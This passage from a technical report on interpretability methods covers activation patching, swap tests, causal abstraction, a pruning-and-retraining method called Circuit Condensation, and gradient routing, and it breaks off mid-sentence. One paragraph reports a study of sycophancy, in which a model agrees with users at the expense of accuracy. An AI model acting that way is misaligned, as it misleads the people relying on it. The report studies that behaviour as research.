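*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Replacing the head's output with its value on a random prompt breaks the behaviour, so the head is necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's normal output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's does not. Unlike the release signal, this head supplies part of the information the answer depends on, but inspecting the head would still miss the step that produces the answer.

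Some heads in real models specify which task to perform. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this representation, which they call a function vector, to an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the example of a vector taken from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow". The model answers "bad" when this vector is added to the prompt "good:". The vector specifies "give the opposite", but other components have to find the opposite of "good".

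This is close to a release signal, though function vectors often also contain information about the set of possible answers. They are harder to find in some models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its attempts to trigger tasks with function vectors failed on Gemma 3 models.

Neuroscientists call a brain region instructive if it provides information that the task uses, and permissive if the task requires it at the time but uses no information from it. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, investigated which role the primary visual cortex plays when mice detect faint patterns. Silencing it on a third of the trials severely impaired the mice. When the researchers silenced it throughout every session for six days, the mice largely recovered, but the impairment returned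 once the silencing was intermittent again. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the region is instructive, because the areas that depend on a permissive region should have adjusted to its absence by the time intermittent silencing resumed.

A language model doesn't adjust to an ablation without training, but it seems feasible to run a related test by removing the head and training a constant vector in its place. In the first example above, a single number would restore full performance, but no constant could replace a head that supplies the answer. The test would miss the head whose copy has to agree with the MLP's.

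### Swapping the head's content

A stronger test still uses interchange ablation but requires the model to switch to the answer of the prompt that supplied the head's output, not just lose the right one. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a similar experiment on monkeys judging sounds. Electrically stimulating a site in one auditory area shifted their choices towards the category that matched the site's preferred frequency, which shows more about the site's role than silencing it would.

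The second prompt determines what the test can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while inserting them from an Italian version locates those that represent the language. For IOI, a second prompt with new names can separate several roles at once. Suppose the model runs on "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the inserted output comes from "Bob and Alice went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where the answer is "Bob". The predictions below are this report's own inferences from Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, and they assume that no other pathway interferes.

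| Model's answer after the swap | What the head probably carries |
|---|---|
| "Bob" | The name itself |
| "John" | The position of the repeated name |
| "Mary" | Nothing that differs between the prompts |
| No preference between names | A signal that must match the rest of the prompt |

A name mover should give "Bob". An S-inhibition head mainly signals which position the name movers should avoid. In the second prompt, "Alice" is in that position. "Mary" is in the same position in the first prompt, so the model should switch to "John". A removal test would show a failure in both cases.

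A failed swap is harder to interpret, because a second head that carries the same answer can cancel the swapped head's effect. The swap test is therefore more informative once training has removed the other routes to the answer. In a model without this training, researchers can swap at once all the heads they suspect of carrying the answer.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction uses the swap test as a standard for judging explanations. Researchers write the algorithm they think the network follows as a small causal model with named variables, then align each variable with a part of the network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), if swapping a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as swapping the aligned part of the network, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

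Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, and $h$ the head aligned with variable $v$. For a set $P$ of prompt pairs $(x, x')$, interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,x') \in P} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, N_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = A_{v \leftarrow v(x')}(x) \,\right].$$

The subscript $h \leftarrow h(x')$ means that the head takes the value it has on $x'$ while the network otherwise runs on $x$. The bracket equals 1 when the network and the algorithm agree. A perfect score is rare in large models, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the proportion of cases in which they agree to measure how closely the network approximates the algorithm.

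A simple algorithm for IOI has two variables. The first is the position of the repeated name, and the second is the answer, which is the name at the other position. Aligning the position with the S-inhibition heads and the answer with the name movers gives the predictions "John" and "Bob" in the table above. Researchers can also train a network directly to pass such tests, a method called interchange intervention training.

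The two inputs in each pair need different answers. With two equally common answers, half of all random pairs share an answer. On those pairs, swapping a head that carries only a release signal leaves the correct answer in place, so the head would score 50% without carrying the answer.

An algorithm can also be too simple to explain much. If its only variable is the answer, any component that the finished answer passes through can score 100%. The score then shows that the head determines the output, but not how the model found the answer. Both cautions are this report's own arguments.

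### What inspecting the head reveals

A head may pass the swap test because its input already contains the answer. Suppose an MLP computes "even", the designated head copies it, and later layers read only the head's copy. Removing the head destroys the behaviour and swapping its output changes the answer as predicted, although the head only relays what the MLP computed. Heimersheim and Nanda raise the underlying problem that restoring a late component can restore the behaviour because its value already reflects everything computed before it. When training ablates only heads, the objective does not discourage such a relay, which may be easier to learn than the whole computation.

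Path patching can trace the computation further back. It changes what one component receives from another while leaving every other connection unchanged. In IOI, researchers could change only the S-inhibition signal that reaches the name movers' queries. If the answer switches to the other name in the same prompt, components before the name movers determined the choice. Watching the name movers may still be enough for monitoring, but it wouldn't show how the model detected the repeated name.

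The head may also serve several functions. Kadem and Zheng cite a study of a four-layer transformer in which one head performed different functions in different contexts. They conclude that ablation can show that a head is important without showing which function it serves. Training doesn't remove this problem, because the KL term protects whatever else the head did. One remedy is to swap only part of the head's output. *Causal Abstraction* allows this by transforming the activations into new coordinates and then swapping selected ones. The more freely researchers can search for the right coordinates, the more they need to check the result on prompts not used in the search.

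A necessary head can look ordinary on other measures. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and found that ablating one head in layer 30 had a clear effect. That head had not stood out on any of six measures, including the spread of its attention and the size of its output. In the same study, the two most influential heads in layer 22 each contributed to several types of sycophancy.

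### The original model or only the altered one

Researchers often want to understand the original model, but the trained one may work differently. Senthil Kumar's experiments on four tasks and eight models provide the most direct evidence. They alternate between pruning edges and training an adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges.

There is good evidence that the resulting circuits describe the original models. Senthil Kumar ranked the edges of each unmodified model by estimated importance and kept the smallest set that preserved accuracy. The median share of the trained circuit's edges included in this set was 100%, compared with 8% expected by chance. The trained circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. They also helped predict the original model's mistakes, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.894, compared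 with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified models. Only 11 of the 32 combinations of model and task were suitable for this comparison, and much larger circuits from the unmodified models scored higher, at 0.981.

One argument against is that the training compares outputs but doesn't constrain how the model produces them, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that shared edges can't prove the computation is the same once the weights have changed, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning made a previous account of a model's circuit out of date. The outputs don't match exactly either, since the median KL divergence from the original was 0.215, about as much as changing the probabilities of two words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.61 and 0.39. On harder IOI prompts, performance fell in three of the four model families. The GPT-2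 circuit also omitted nine of the 26 published heads, including all the previous-token heads.

In the swap test on IOI, the trained circuit followed the published algorithm more consistently than the unmodified model did. This result can support either view. It suggests training isolated a mechanism already present in the original model, but it also means the two models respond differently to the same intervention.

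This report adds a further objection, that claims of necessity can't carry over to the original model when the training works as intended. The training is meant to make the model fail without heads that the original could do without, so "the model needs these heads" is true of the altered model but false of the original. A claim about what the heads compute could still hold for both. To check it, researchers could ablate, in the original model, the alternative pathways that training removed, and then swap the designated heads' content. If the answer changes as it does in the altered model, the heads probably do the same job in both, although in the original they are only one of several routes to the answer. Someone who plans to use the altered model doesn't need this check, because the circuit already describes that model.

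## Pruning and retraining until few connections carry the behaviour

Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation, a preprint from August 2026, applies part of the idea behind the four-term objective to real language models. It prunes some of the model's connections, retrains the model to work without them, and repeats. Researchers choose the behaviour, but the pruning determines which heads remain, so they can't designate heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, for example. The method targets one behaviour at a time, unlike *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which makes attention between tokens sparser in general.

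### The objective and the loop

The procedure adjusts the gates $z$, which open or close each edge, and the weights $\theta$ of a low-rank adapter. The model's own weights stay fixed. The aim is

$$\min_{z,\theta} \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05 .$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of open edges, $\text{acc}(z,\theta)$ is the task accuracy with only those edges open, and $\text{acc}_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy with every edge open. A closed edge carries the value from a matched prompt, as in interchange ablation. The last constraint protects off-target performance. In it, $\rho(\theta)$ is the adapted model's perplexity on a fixed set of other prompts divided by the original model's, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.

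This objective has counterparts to the earlier objective's sufficiency and KL terms but not to its necessity term, so it doesn't penalise what the closed edges could do if reopened.

GPT-2 small has $2^{2041}$ possible settings of the gates, so the procedure searches greedily. It starts with every edge open and an adapter that changes nothing. In each round it first ranks the open edges by EAP-IG, the gradient-based estimate that several circuit studies use. The score of an edge from writer $w$ to reader $r$ is

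$$s_{wr} = (a_w - \tilde a_w) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} g_r^{(k)},$$

where $a_w - \tilde a_w$ is the change that closing the edge would make, and $g_r^{(k)}$ is the gradient of the task measure with respect to the reader's input. The five gradients come from points between the matched prompt's activations and the current ones. A single gradient can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if closing the edge would do real damage. The scores are still rough. On a coarser graph of GPT-2 with 325 edges, their rank correlation with exact ablation effects was 0.545.

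The procedure then closes the lowest-ranked 30% of open edges and trains the adapter for up to 500 steps, with those edges closed, to reproduce the original model's output distribution. Senthil Kumar calls this step healing. The procedure tests the result on 2,000 validation prompts. It accepts the cut only if the perplexity constraint holds and both the pruned circuit and the adapted model with every edge open stay within 0.05 of the baseline accuracy. Otherwise it restores the previous gates and adapter and tries a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

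Ten cuts of 30% would reduce GPT-2's 2,041 edges to 58, the median size the procedure reached on IOI. Restoring the earlier state matters because general language ability holds up for many rounds and then collapses within one, so a penalty in the loss would give little warning.

### How small the circuits became

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours: IOI, subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun ("The keys to the cabinet are"), induction on a word pair that has already appeared four times, and docstrings, in which the model describes a Python function and must supply its third argument. The eight models were GPT-2 small and seven from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. Testing each behaviour on each model with three random seeds gave 96 runs. In every task the model predicts one token, and its answer counts as correct if it ranks the right token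 above a short list of alternatives. The table gives the median number of edges left.

| Model | All edges | IOI | Agreement | Induction | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,993 | 18 | 263 | 104 | 519 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,329 | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10,745 | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
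| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13,833 | 94 | 205 | 228 | 475 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

The main comparison is with circuits that EAP-IG finds in the unmodified models when the same loss of accuracy is allowed. The condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a geometric mean factor of 8.1 and a maximum of 316. The mean factor was about 18 for both IOI and induction, 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for docstrings. In the two exceptions, the condensed circuit had more edges than the EAP-IG circuit: 453 against 240 for agreement in GPT-2, and 1,877 against 798 for docstrings in Qwen3-0.6B.

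The smallest circuits came from the Gemma models, where the perplexity constraint almost never stopped the pruning because retraining improved perplexity on the check prompts. In the other model families, the constraint rejected 15–20% of proposed cuts. Without Gemma, the average reduction falls to 5.8, and condensation does better in 22 of 24 combinations.

Three edges can be enough for induction in a model with a billion parameters because the edge count excludes everything that happens inside the heads and MLPs, and closed edges still carry the matched prompt's values. The open edges only have to carry what differs between the two prompts. In the induction task, the matched prompt replaces the second word of the pair throughout but keeps the repetition. The signal that marks a position as following the first word is therefore nearly the same in both runs, and the model receives it even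 through closed edges. The circuit still has to carry the identity of the second word, but much of the pattern matching doesn't depend on the open edges.

For the same reason, the circuits may fail under another kind of ablation. With mean ablation, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Frozen circuits that close a similar share of edges are also sensitive to the kind of ablation.

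### Whether retraining or searching makes the difference

To test whether the circuits were small merely because the procedure searches well, Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter. The resulting circuits were 7.4 times as large on average, and larger in 29 of 32 combinations, so the weight updates account for most of the reduction in size. The search without training was a slightly stronger baseline than EAP-IG.

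The frozen baselines do not include Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Edge Pruning might have narrowed the gap, because it learns which edges to keep by gradient descent instead of ranking them once.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers also shrank the circuits that EAP-IG found, to about half their size in the unmodified models. In experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, fine-tuning added heads to the IOI circuit. Both results can be true because fine-tuning also increases the margin by which the right answer wins, and a model with a larger margin can lose more edges before it makes a mistake. The condensed circuits were still smaller, by a factor of 4.7 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning also did more damage to predictions on other text, raising perplexity on the check prompts by 37%, whereas condensation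 allows a rise of at most 5%.

Other controls removed one part of the procedure at a time. Training the adapter with every edge open barely changed how importance was spread across edges, so retraining does not concentrate the behaviour without pruning. Pruning in random order had to keep at least 2.6 times as many edges in every run to stay accurate. The effect was also specific to the target behaviour. Condensing IOI shrank the circuit that a frozen search then found for IOI by a median factor of 16, while circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. Condensing induction, agreement or docstrings likewise shrank only the target's circuit, by factors of 8, 4 and 2 respectively.

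Learning the gates and the adapter together was less dependable than pruning in rounds. It produced a circuit that met the accuracy and perplexity limits in only 12 of 32 combinations, even with several sparsity settings to choose from in each. Five of those circuits were smaller than the condensed circuits. This count is biased in favour of joint training, because Senthil Kumar chose its settings separately for each combination and used the test data to decide which ones qualified.

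One of the five is the IOI circuit in GPT-2, which has 5 edges instead of 58. Five edges can come from at most five components, so this circuit leaves out most of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues documented. The smaller circuit may be more useful for getting a simple altered model than for studying the original. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on weight-sparse models (which have most of their weights set to zero), raises the same concern. It presents evidence that pruning can "find" circuits that weren't really present in the model, and warns against pursuing only small size and good task performance.

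### Removing the circuit

To test whether the model needs the retained edges, Senthil Kumar closed all of them and left every other edge open. As a control, Senthil Kumar instead closed the same number of randomly chosen edges. The table gives median accuracy over models and seeds. The last two columns show the results of tests on single edges and on subsets of edges.

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed | Edges necessary alone | Circuits with no smaller working subset |
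|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 15% | 2 of 7 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% | none small enough to test |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% | 6 of 6 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 2.5% | 3 of 6 |

The IOI figure is the easiest to interpret. The matched prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Both "John" and "Mary" now occur once, so the values passing through the closed edges favour neither name. Accuracy fell to 0.52, close to the chance level of 0.50. It should have stayed higher if a complete route to the answer had remained outside the circuit. If closing every edge in the graph would give exactly 0.50, the necessity of the retained set is 0.96.

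In the other three tasks, the matched prompt has a different correct answer, so the values inserted at the closed edges push the model towards that answer. This explains how agreement could fall to 0.22, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options. As with any interchange ablation, a weaker alternative pathway could still exist but be overridden by the inserted values.

Random edges are also a weak control. Most edges in a large graph matter little to any one task, and only 157 of GPT-2's 2,041 edges lead directly to the logits, so a random set of 58 would contain four or five of those. A control set with the same mix of layers and readers would be stricter. More importantly, the preprint doesn't report the same cut in the unmodified model, which may already have needed many of these edges. The results show that the condensed model depends on the retained set, but not how much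 of that dependence the training created.

### Single edges, subsets and pairs

The model depends on the whole set of retained edges but not on most of them individually. Senthil Kumar closed each retained edge separately and counted it as individually necessary if accuracy fell by at least 0.05, or about five of the 96 test prompts. The median share of individually necessary edges ranged from 2.5% to 15% across tasks. In circuits with at most 8 edges the median was 100%, while the largest docstring circuit had no individually necessary edges. The median for frozen circuits of matched accuracy was zero.

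These percentages are for edges, and a head may have several. Closing one edge of a head can have little effect even if ablating the whole head would severely damage the behaviour. The preprint also doesn't specify whether the edges outside the circuit were open during this test. If they were closed, the test measures which edges can be removed without much effect when the circuit runs alone, whereas individual necessity was defined earlier with the rest of the model intact.

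For 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the edges, 5,952 in total. Eleven circuits had no smaller subset that kept the required accuracy. Seven of the other eight had only one to three removable edges, but the remaining one had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Judging by the circuit sizes, 17 of the 19 came from the two Gemma models, where the perplexity constraint had little effect. GPT-2's circuits are much too large to test this way, so there is no comparable evidence for that model.

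A minimal circuit can include a head that the full model doesn't need. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, a minimal circuit may contain only one of them, and the full model can use the other when that one is removed. The subset tests therefore show only that the circuit has no spare parts. Testing for routes outside it requires cutting the circuit in the full model.

Senthil Kumar also closed pairs of edges and compared the joint damage with the sum of the damage from closing each edge alone. The experiment covered 48 runs and 169,476 ablations. Every circuit, including the three-edge Gemma circuits, contained pairs whose joint damage differed from that sum. In the median circuit, each edge interacted with an average of 7.4 others.

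In 87% of the strong interactions, closing both edges did less damage than their separate effects would predict. This AND-like pattern is expected when the edges are successive steps of the same route. It can also arise when closing the first edge removes most of the logit margin and leaves little for the second to remove, which is Senthil Kumar's explanation. Either way, ranking the edges by their single effects would misrepresent how the circuit works. The circuit's small size makes it practical to measure the interactions, whereas testing all pairs in the matched frozen circuits would take a median of 55 times as many ablations.

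### The condensed IOI circuit

GPT-2's IOI circuit can be compared head by head with the one published by Wang and colleagues. The condensed circuit had a median of 24 heads across the three seeds, 17 of which have published roles. At the same accuracy, the frozen search returned 61 heads, 25 of which have published roles. A larger share of the condensed circuit's heads therefore have published roles, but it misses more of the published heads. It kept all three primary name movers and dropped three of the eight backup name movers.

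The choice of matched prompt can explain why the two previous-token heads are missing. These heads act on the word after the first "John", and the matched prompt is identical up to the second "John". Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the heads write the same vectors at that word in both runs. Closing their edges therefore changes nothing there, even if the model relies on them heavily. With a matched prompt that altered the first clause, pruning might have kept them.

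The remaining heads work on their own. The condensed circuit reached 0.94 accuracy with only its 20 highest-ranked heads. The frozen circuit was at chance with 20 heads and needed 60 to match that accuracy.

Senthil Kumar also ran the kind of content-swap test described in the previous section. The test aligned one variable of the published algorithm with the name movers. It aligned an intermediate variable, the signal about which name to avoid, with the S-inhibition heads. The score is the share of 200 prompt pairs on which the swap produced the predicted answer.

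| Swapped heads | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Heads without a published role | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The name movers pass almost perfectly in all three cases. They supply the name themselves, unlike the head in the earlier counterexample, which only released an answer from elsewhere. Training made no difference here because the published account already described this step well.

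Swapping the signal from the S-inhibition heads is a more informative test. In the unmodified model, the swap gave the predicted answer on fewer than two thirds of the pairs, probably because other routes still carried the original signal and competed with the swapped one. In the condensed circuit, the swap nearly always worked. Training may have removed the competing routes, but the 0.930 was measured with the pruned edges closed, which would block those routes even if the weights behind them still worked. Running the same swap in the condensed model with every edge open would distinguish between the two explanations.

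Circuit size also complicates the comparison, since smaller circuits tend to score higher on this test. Senthil Kumar tried to control for this by cutting the frozen circuit to the same number of edges as the condensed one. The reduced frozen circuit performed IOI at chance in two of three seeds, which leaves one usable comparison. In that seed, the condensed circuit scored 0.965 and the reduced frozen circuit scored 0.845.

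Another control tested whether the particular heads matter by moving each retained head-to-logits edge to a different head in the same layer. In six of seven circuits, accuracy fell from between 0.93 and 1.00 to within 0.13 of its level with all edges closed. The exception was IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy was still 0.79, compared with 0.52 with all edges closed, perhaps because another of the layer's 32 heads has a similar function. Adding a random edge had no effect. The replacement heads evidently can't take over as they are, but this control doesn't test for heads that change their behaviour when another head is removed.

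### Whether the dropped backups still work

Senthil Kumar claims that a search for the smallest sufficient circuit should be expected to drop the three backup name movers. A head that contributes little on normal prompts gets a low score, so the procedure closes its edges early, whether or not the head could still take over if other heads were disabled. The loss of these heads therefore does not by itself show that training removed part of the model's redundancy.

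The retraining gives no strong reason to expect that it can't. In the earlier toy model, heads $a$ and $b$ start at $a = b = 1/2$ and the correct output is 1. Suppose the procedure closes $b$'s edge and the matched prompt supplies a neutral value of 0. Healing then minimises

$$(a - 1)^2,$$

which raises $a$ to 1 and doesn't involve $b$ at all. When all edges are open again, $b$ still contributes 1/2. The output is 3/2, which is too confident but correct, so the accuracy check passes. Removing $a$ leaves 1/2, which is also correct. The circuit is small and sufficient, and the alternative pathway is exactly as strong as before.

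Random ablation of $b$ avoids this because $b$ is sometimes present during training, and the loss then penalises the overshoot. Condensation keeps a closed edge closed in every later healing step. In a real model, the adapter changes weights throughout the network, so it may weaken a dropped head by accident, but the training objective doesn't encourage this.

The evidence in the appendices is inconclusive for IOI. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.52 when the whole circuit was closed and everything else was open, including the dropped backups. However, this also closed edges from earlier heads in the circuit, including those that carry the S-inhibition signal. All heads in a layer share one attention input in this graph, so closing the edge from an S-inhibition head to layer 9 removes its signal from the backups in that layer as well as from the name movers. A backup without the information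 it needs would fail even if the head itself still worked.

A small experiment is still needed to test whether training made the primary name movers necessary. Researchers could open every edge of the condensed GPT-2, ablate only the primary name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), and measure the logit difference. In the original model, Gong and colleagues saw only a small fall, because the backups contributed more. A much larger fall in the condensed model, with no rise in the backups' contribution, would show that training had made the primary heads necessary. This result is doubtful because the circuit still contains five backups.

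*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses necessity more directly. It learns masks over the weight changes from fine-tuning to confine the fine-tuned behaviour to a sparse part of the model, and describes that part as necessary by construction. This is plausible for a behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, because the model lacked it before those changes, but the argument doesn't help with IOI, which GPT-2 could already do.

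### Costs, failures and replication

Perplexity stayed within the constraint on the prompts used to check it, but rose more on other text. The median increase was 9% on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text that the procedure never uses. This may be partly because only 40 of the 320 check prompts are general prose. Of the rest, 160 resemble the IOI or docstring tasks, 80 are mathematics problems and 40 come from a history task.

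Docstrings and agreement gave the weakest reductions in circuit size. Senthil Kumar treats the circuit sizes for these tasks as upper bounds because accuracy on docstrings stayed at 1.000 until the perplexity constraint ended the pruning, and accuracy on agreement could improve as the circuit shrank. GPT-2's docstring circuit is small, but the model barely has the behaviour. Its accuracy was only 0.44, and guessing among the four arguments would give 0.25.

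A run took a median of 2.95 hours on one A100 GPU, ranging from 0.33 hours for GPT-2 to 17.5 hours for Qwen3-4B. Training the adapter took about 11% of this time, and ranking the edges again and testing each cut took most of the rest. Exact ablation of single edges was 3.6 times as fast on the smaller graph, so someone interested only in that analysis would need to repeat it many times to make up for the time the run took.

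Senthil Kumar tried to make targeted edits to the behaviour through the circuit and to monitor the model through the size of its activations, but neither worked. Concentrating the behaviour did not make it easy to edit, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove an ability cleanly by deleting the heads that carry it.

Literature searches found no independent replication. The three seeds produced fairly similar circuits, with the larger of two circuits containing a median of 89% to 95% of the smaller one's edges, depending on the task. The point at which pruning stopped varied more, and IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 8 to 267 edges. Senthil Kumar also repeated 23 earlier runs on a coarser graph in which each attention layer counts as one component. The median change in size was zero, but one IOI circuit in Qwen3-4B grew from 18 edges to 67. These reruns show that the original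 runs were mostly repeatable, but they used the same procedure and seed, so they don't test whether another pruning method, set of prompts or version of the model would lead to the same heads.

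## Fixing the location of a computation by gradients, supervision or sparsity

In Circuit Condensation, pruning determines which heads remain. Other methods influence where a computation forms by controlling which weights learn from which data, training particular components to carry particular information, or leaving the model too few connections to spread the computation widely. Most experiments with these methods train models from scratch, and few test attention heads directly.

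### Gradient routing

Training normally lets every example update every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this so that chosen data update only a chosen region of the network. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works backwards from the loss $L$ to find how it depends on each component's output. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a number that depends on the example. For component $v$ on example $i$, the routed gradient is

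$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where the sum runs over the components $u$ that read the output of $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning through that connection. The forward computation stays the same. In code, the method replaces an activation $h$ with $mh + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(h)$, where $m$ is the mask and $\text{sg}$ passes a value forward but stops its gradient.

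Researchers would route a task to designated heads by setting $m = 1$ for those heads and $m = 0$ for all others on the task's prompts. Components before the designated heads would still learn, because gradients reach them through those heads.

The earlier model with two heads shows what to expect. The output is $a + b$ and the target is 1. If training starts from zero and multiplies the gradient of $b$ by $m$, then $b = ma$ at every step, and training ends at

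$$a = \frac{1}{1+m}, \qquad b = \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

With $m = 1$ each head contributes half, and with $m = 0$ the designated head contributes everything. But if the model starts at $a = b = 1/2$, the loss is already zero, so there is no gradient to route and neither value changes. Gradient routing controls where a model learns something new, but does nothing to remove an existing backup. It would therefore do little to make IOI in GPT-2 small depend on chosen heads unless researchers first destroyed the ability and then had the model relearn it.

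Cloud and colleagues trained their language models from scratch. In their main experiment, they trained a transformer with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories mentioning trees, forests or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. They added 64 MLP neurons to each of the first five layers, routed words typical of these stories to the new neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons. A short round of training on 64 other stories repaired some of the damage to the model's general performance.

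Deleting the added neurons raised the loss on forest stories. Deleting them from a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing had almost no effect, so the dependence came from the routing. This is good evidence that the neurons were necessary as a group, but it doesn't show whether any single neuron was necessary. The added region also contained no attention heads.

Cloud and colleagues also retrained the altered models on 64 forest stories to test whether the ability returned. When every forest story had been labelled, the model that best resisted relearning was one trained from scratch without those stories. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, after adjusting for the general harm caused by routing. When only some forest stories had been labelled, routing beat both alternatives, before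 and after retraining. However, its loss on other stories was worse, and this damage grew with the amount of routed data.

The masks in this experiment reversed some gradients as well as blocking others. For the most strongly routed words, such as "tree", the original neurons in those layers had a mask of −0.75, so they learned in the wrong direction. In the toy model, $m = -0.75$ gives $a = 4$ and $b = -3$. The intact output is correct, but removing $a$ leaves a strong push towards the wrong answer, as does a necessity term that rewards being as wrong as possible. Cloud and colleagues suspected that the two regions were opposing each other in this way. Their preliminary measurements count against this being the full explanation, because the loss on the routed words themselves was lower than in a model that had never seen forest stories.

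The text samples still suggest that deletion damages the model beyond removing its knowledge of forest stories. A model trained without forest stories continues a story about a big oak tree fluently, but turns the oak into a character called Bob who goes shopping. The routed model, with its extra neurons deleted, writes "So one day it got a yummy." One of its two sample stories about a girl called Lily is also missing words.

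### What blocked gradients leave behind

A region can carry information about data that never updated it. Cloud and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder, a network that in this case compressed each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructed it. They routed the handwritten digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other half. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel in the version of the experiment where they trained a different main decoder on each group of digits.

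| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties on the encoding | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Without the penalties, the second half described the digits 0–4 nearly as well as its own digits, although 0–4 had never updated it. Strokes and curves useful for a 7 are also useful for a 4. The penalties, mainly one on the size of the numbers, removed this extra information. Similarly, a language model's head that learns to copy names from ordinary text could also copy them on IOI prompts, even if those prompts never update it. Routing therefore needs a penalty or a necessity term whenever other training data teach the same skill.

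In a second experiment, Cloud and colleagues tested the method in a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. This removal would fail by the net score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use, which subtracts damage to other tasks. A selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of training on ordinary text and an attempt to restore the lost knowledge from two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement reduced this gap only slightly.

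So the routing affected more than the routed words, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned something from routed data, it also helps to predict related text that they didn't route, so training pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. This entry most strongly promoted "California" and its variants, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

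Through absorption, routing a few IOI templates might also draw reworded prompts into the designated heads. This would address the worry that the heads are necessary only on the training templates. But absorption could equally draw in other kinds of name copying that researchers wanted to leave alone. Cloud and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, and that this makes it hard to balance removing a capability against preserving general performance.

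### Training on swapped activations

Gradient routing specifies where learning happens but not what the chosen region should compute, while interchange intervention training specifies both. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) credits interchange intervention training to Geiger and colleagues (2022) and describes it as a way to induce causal structure in a network. The method trains the network to pass the swap test of causal abstraction with an algorithm that researchers have chosen.

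The interchange accuracy defined earlier counts successes, which gives no gradient. Replacing the count with a log-probability gives a loss that training can minimise:

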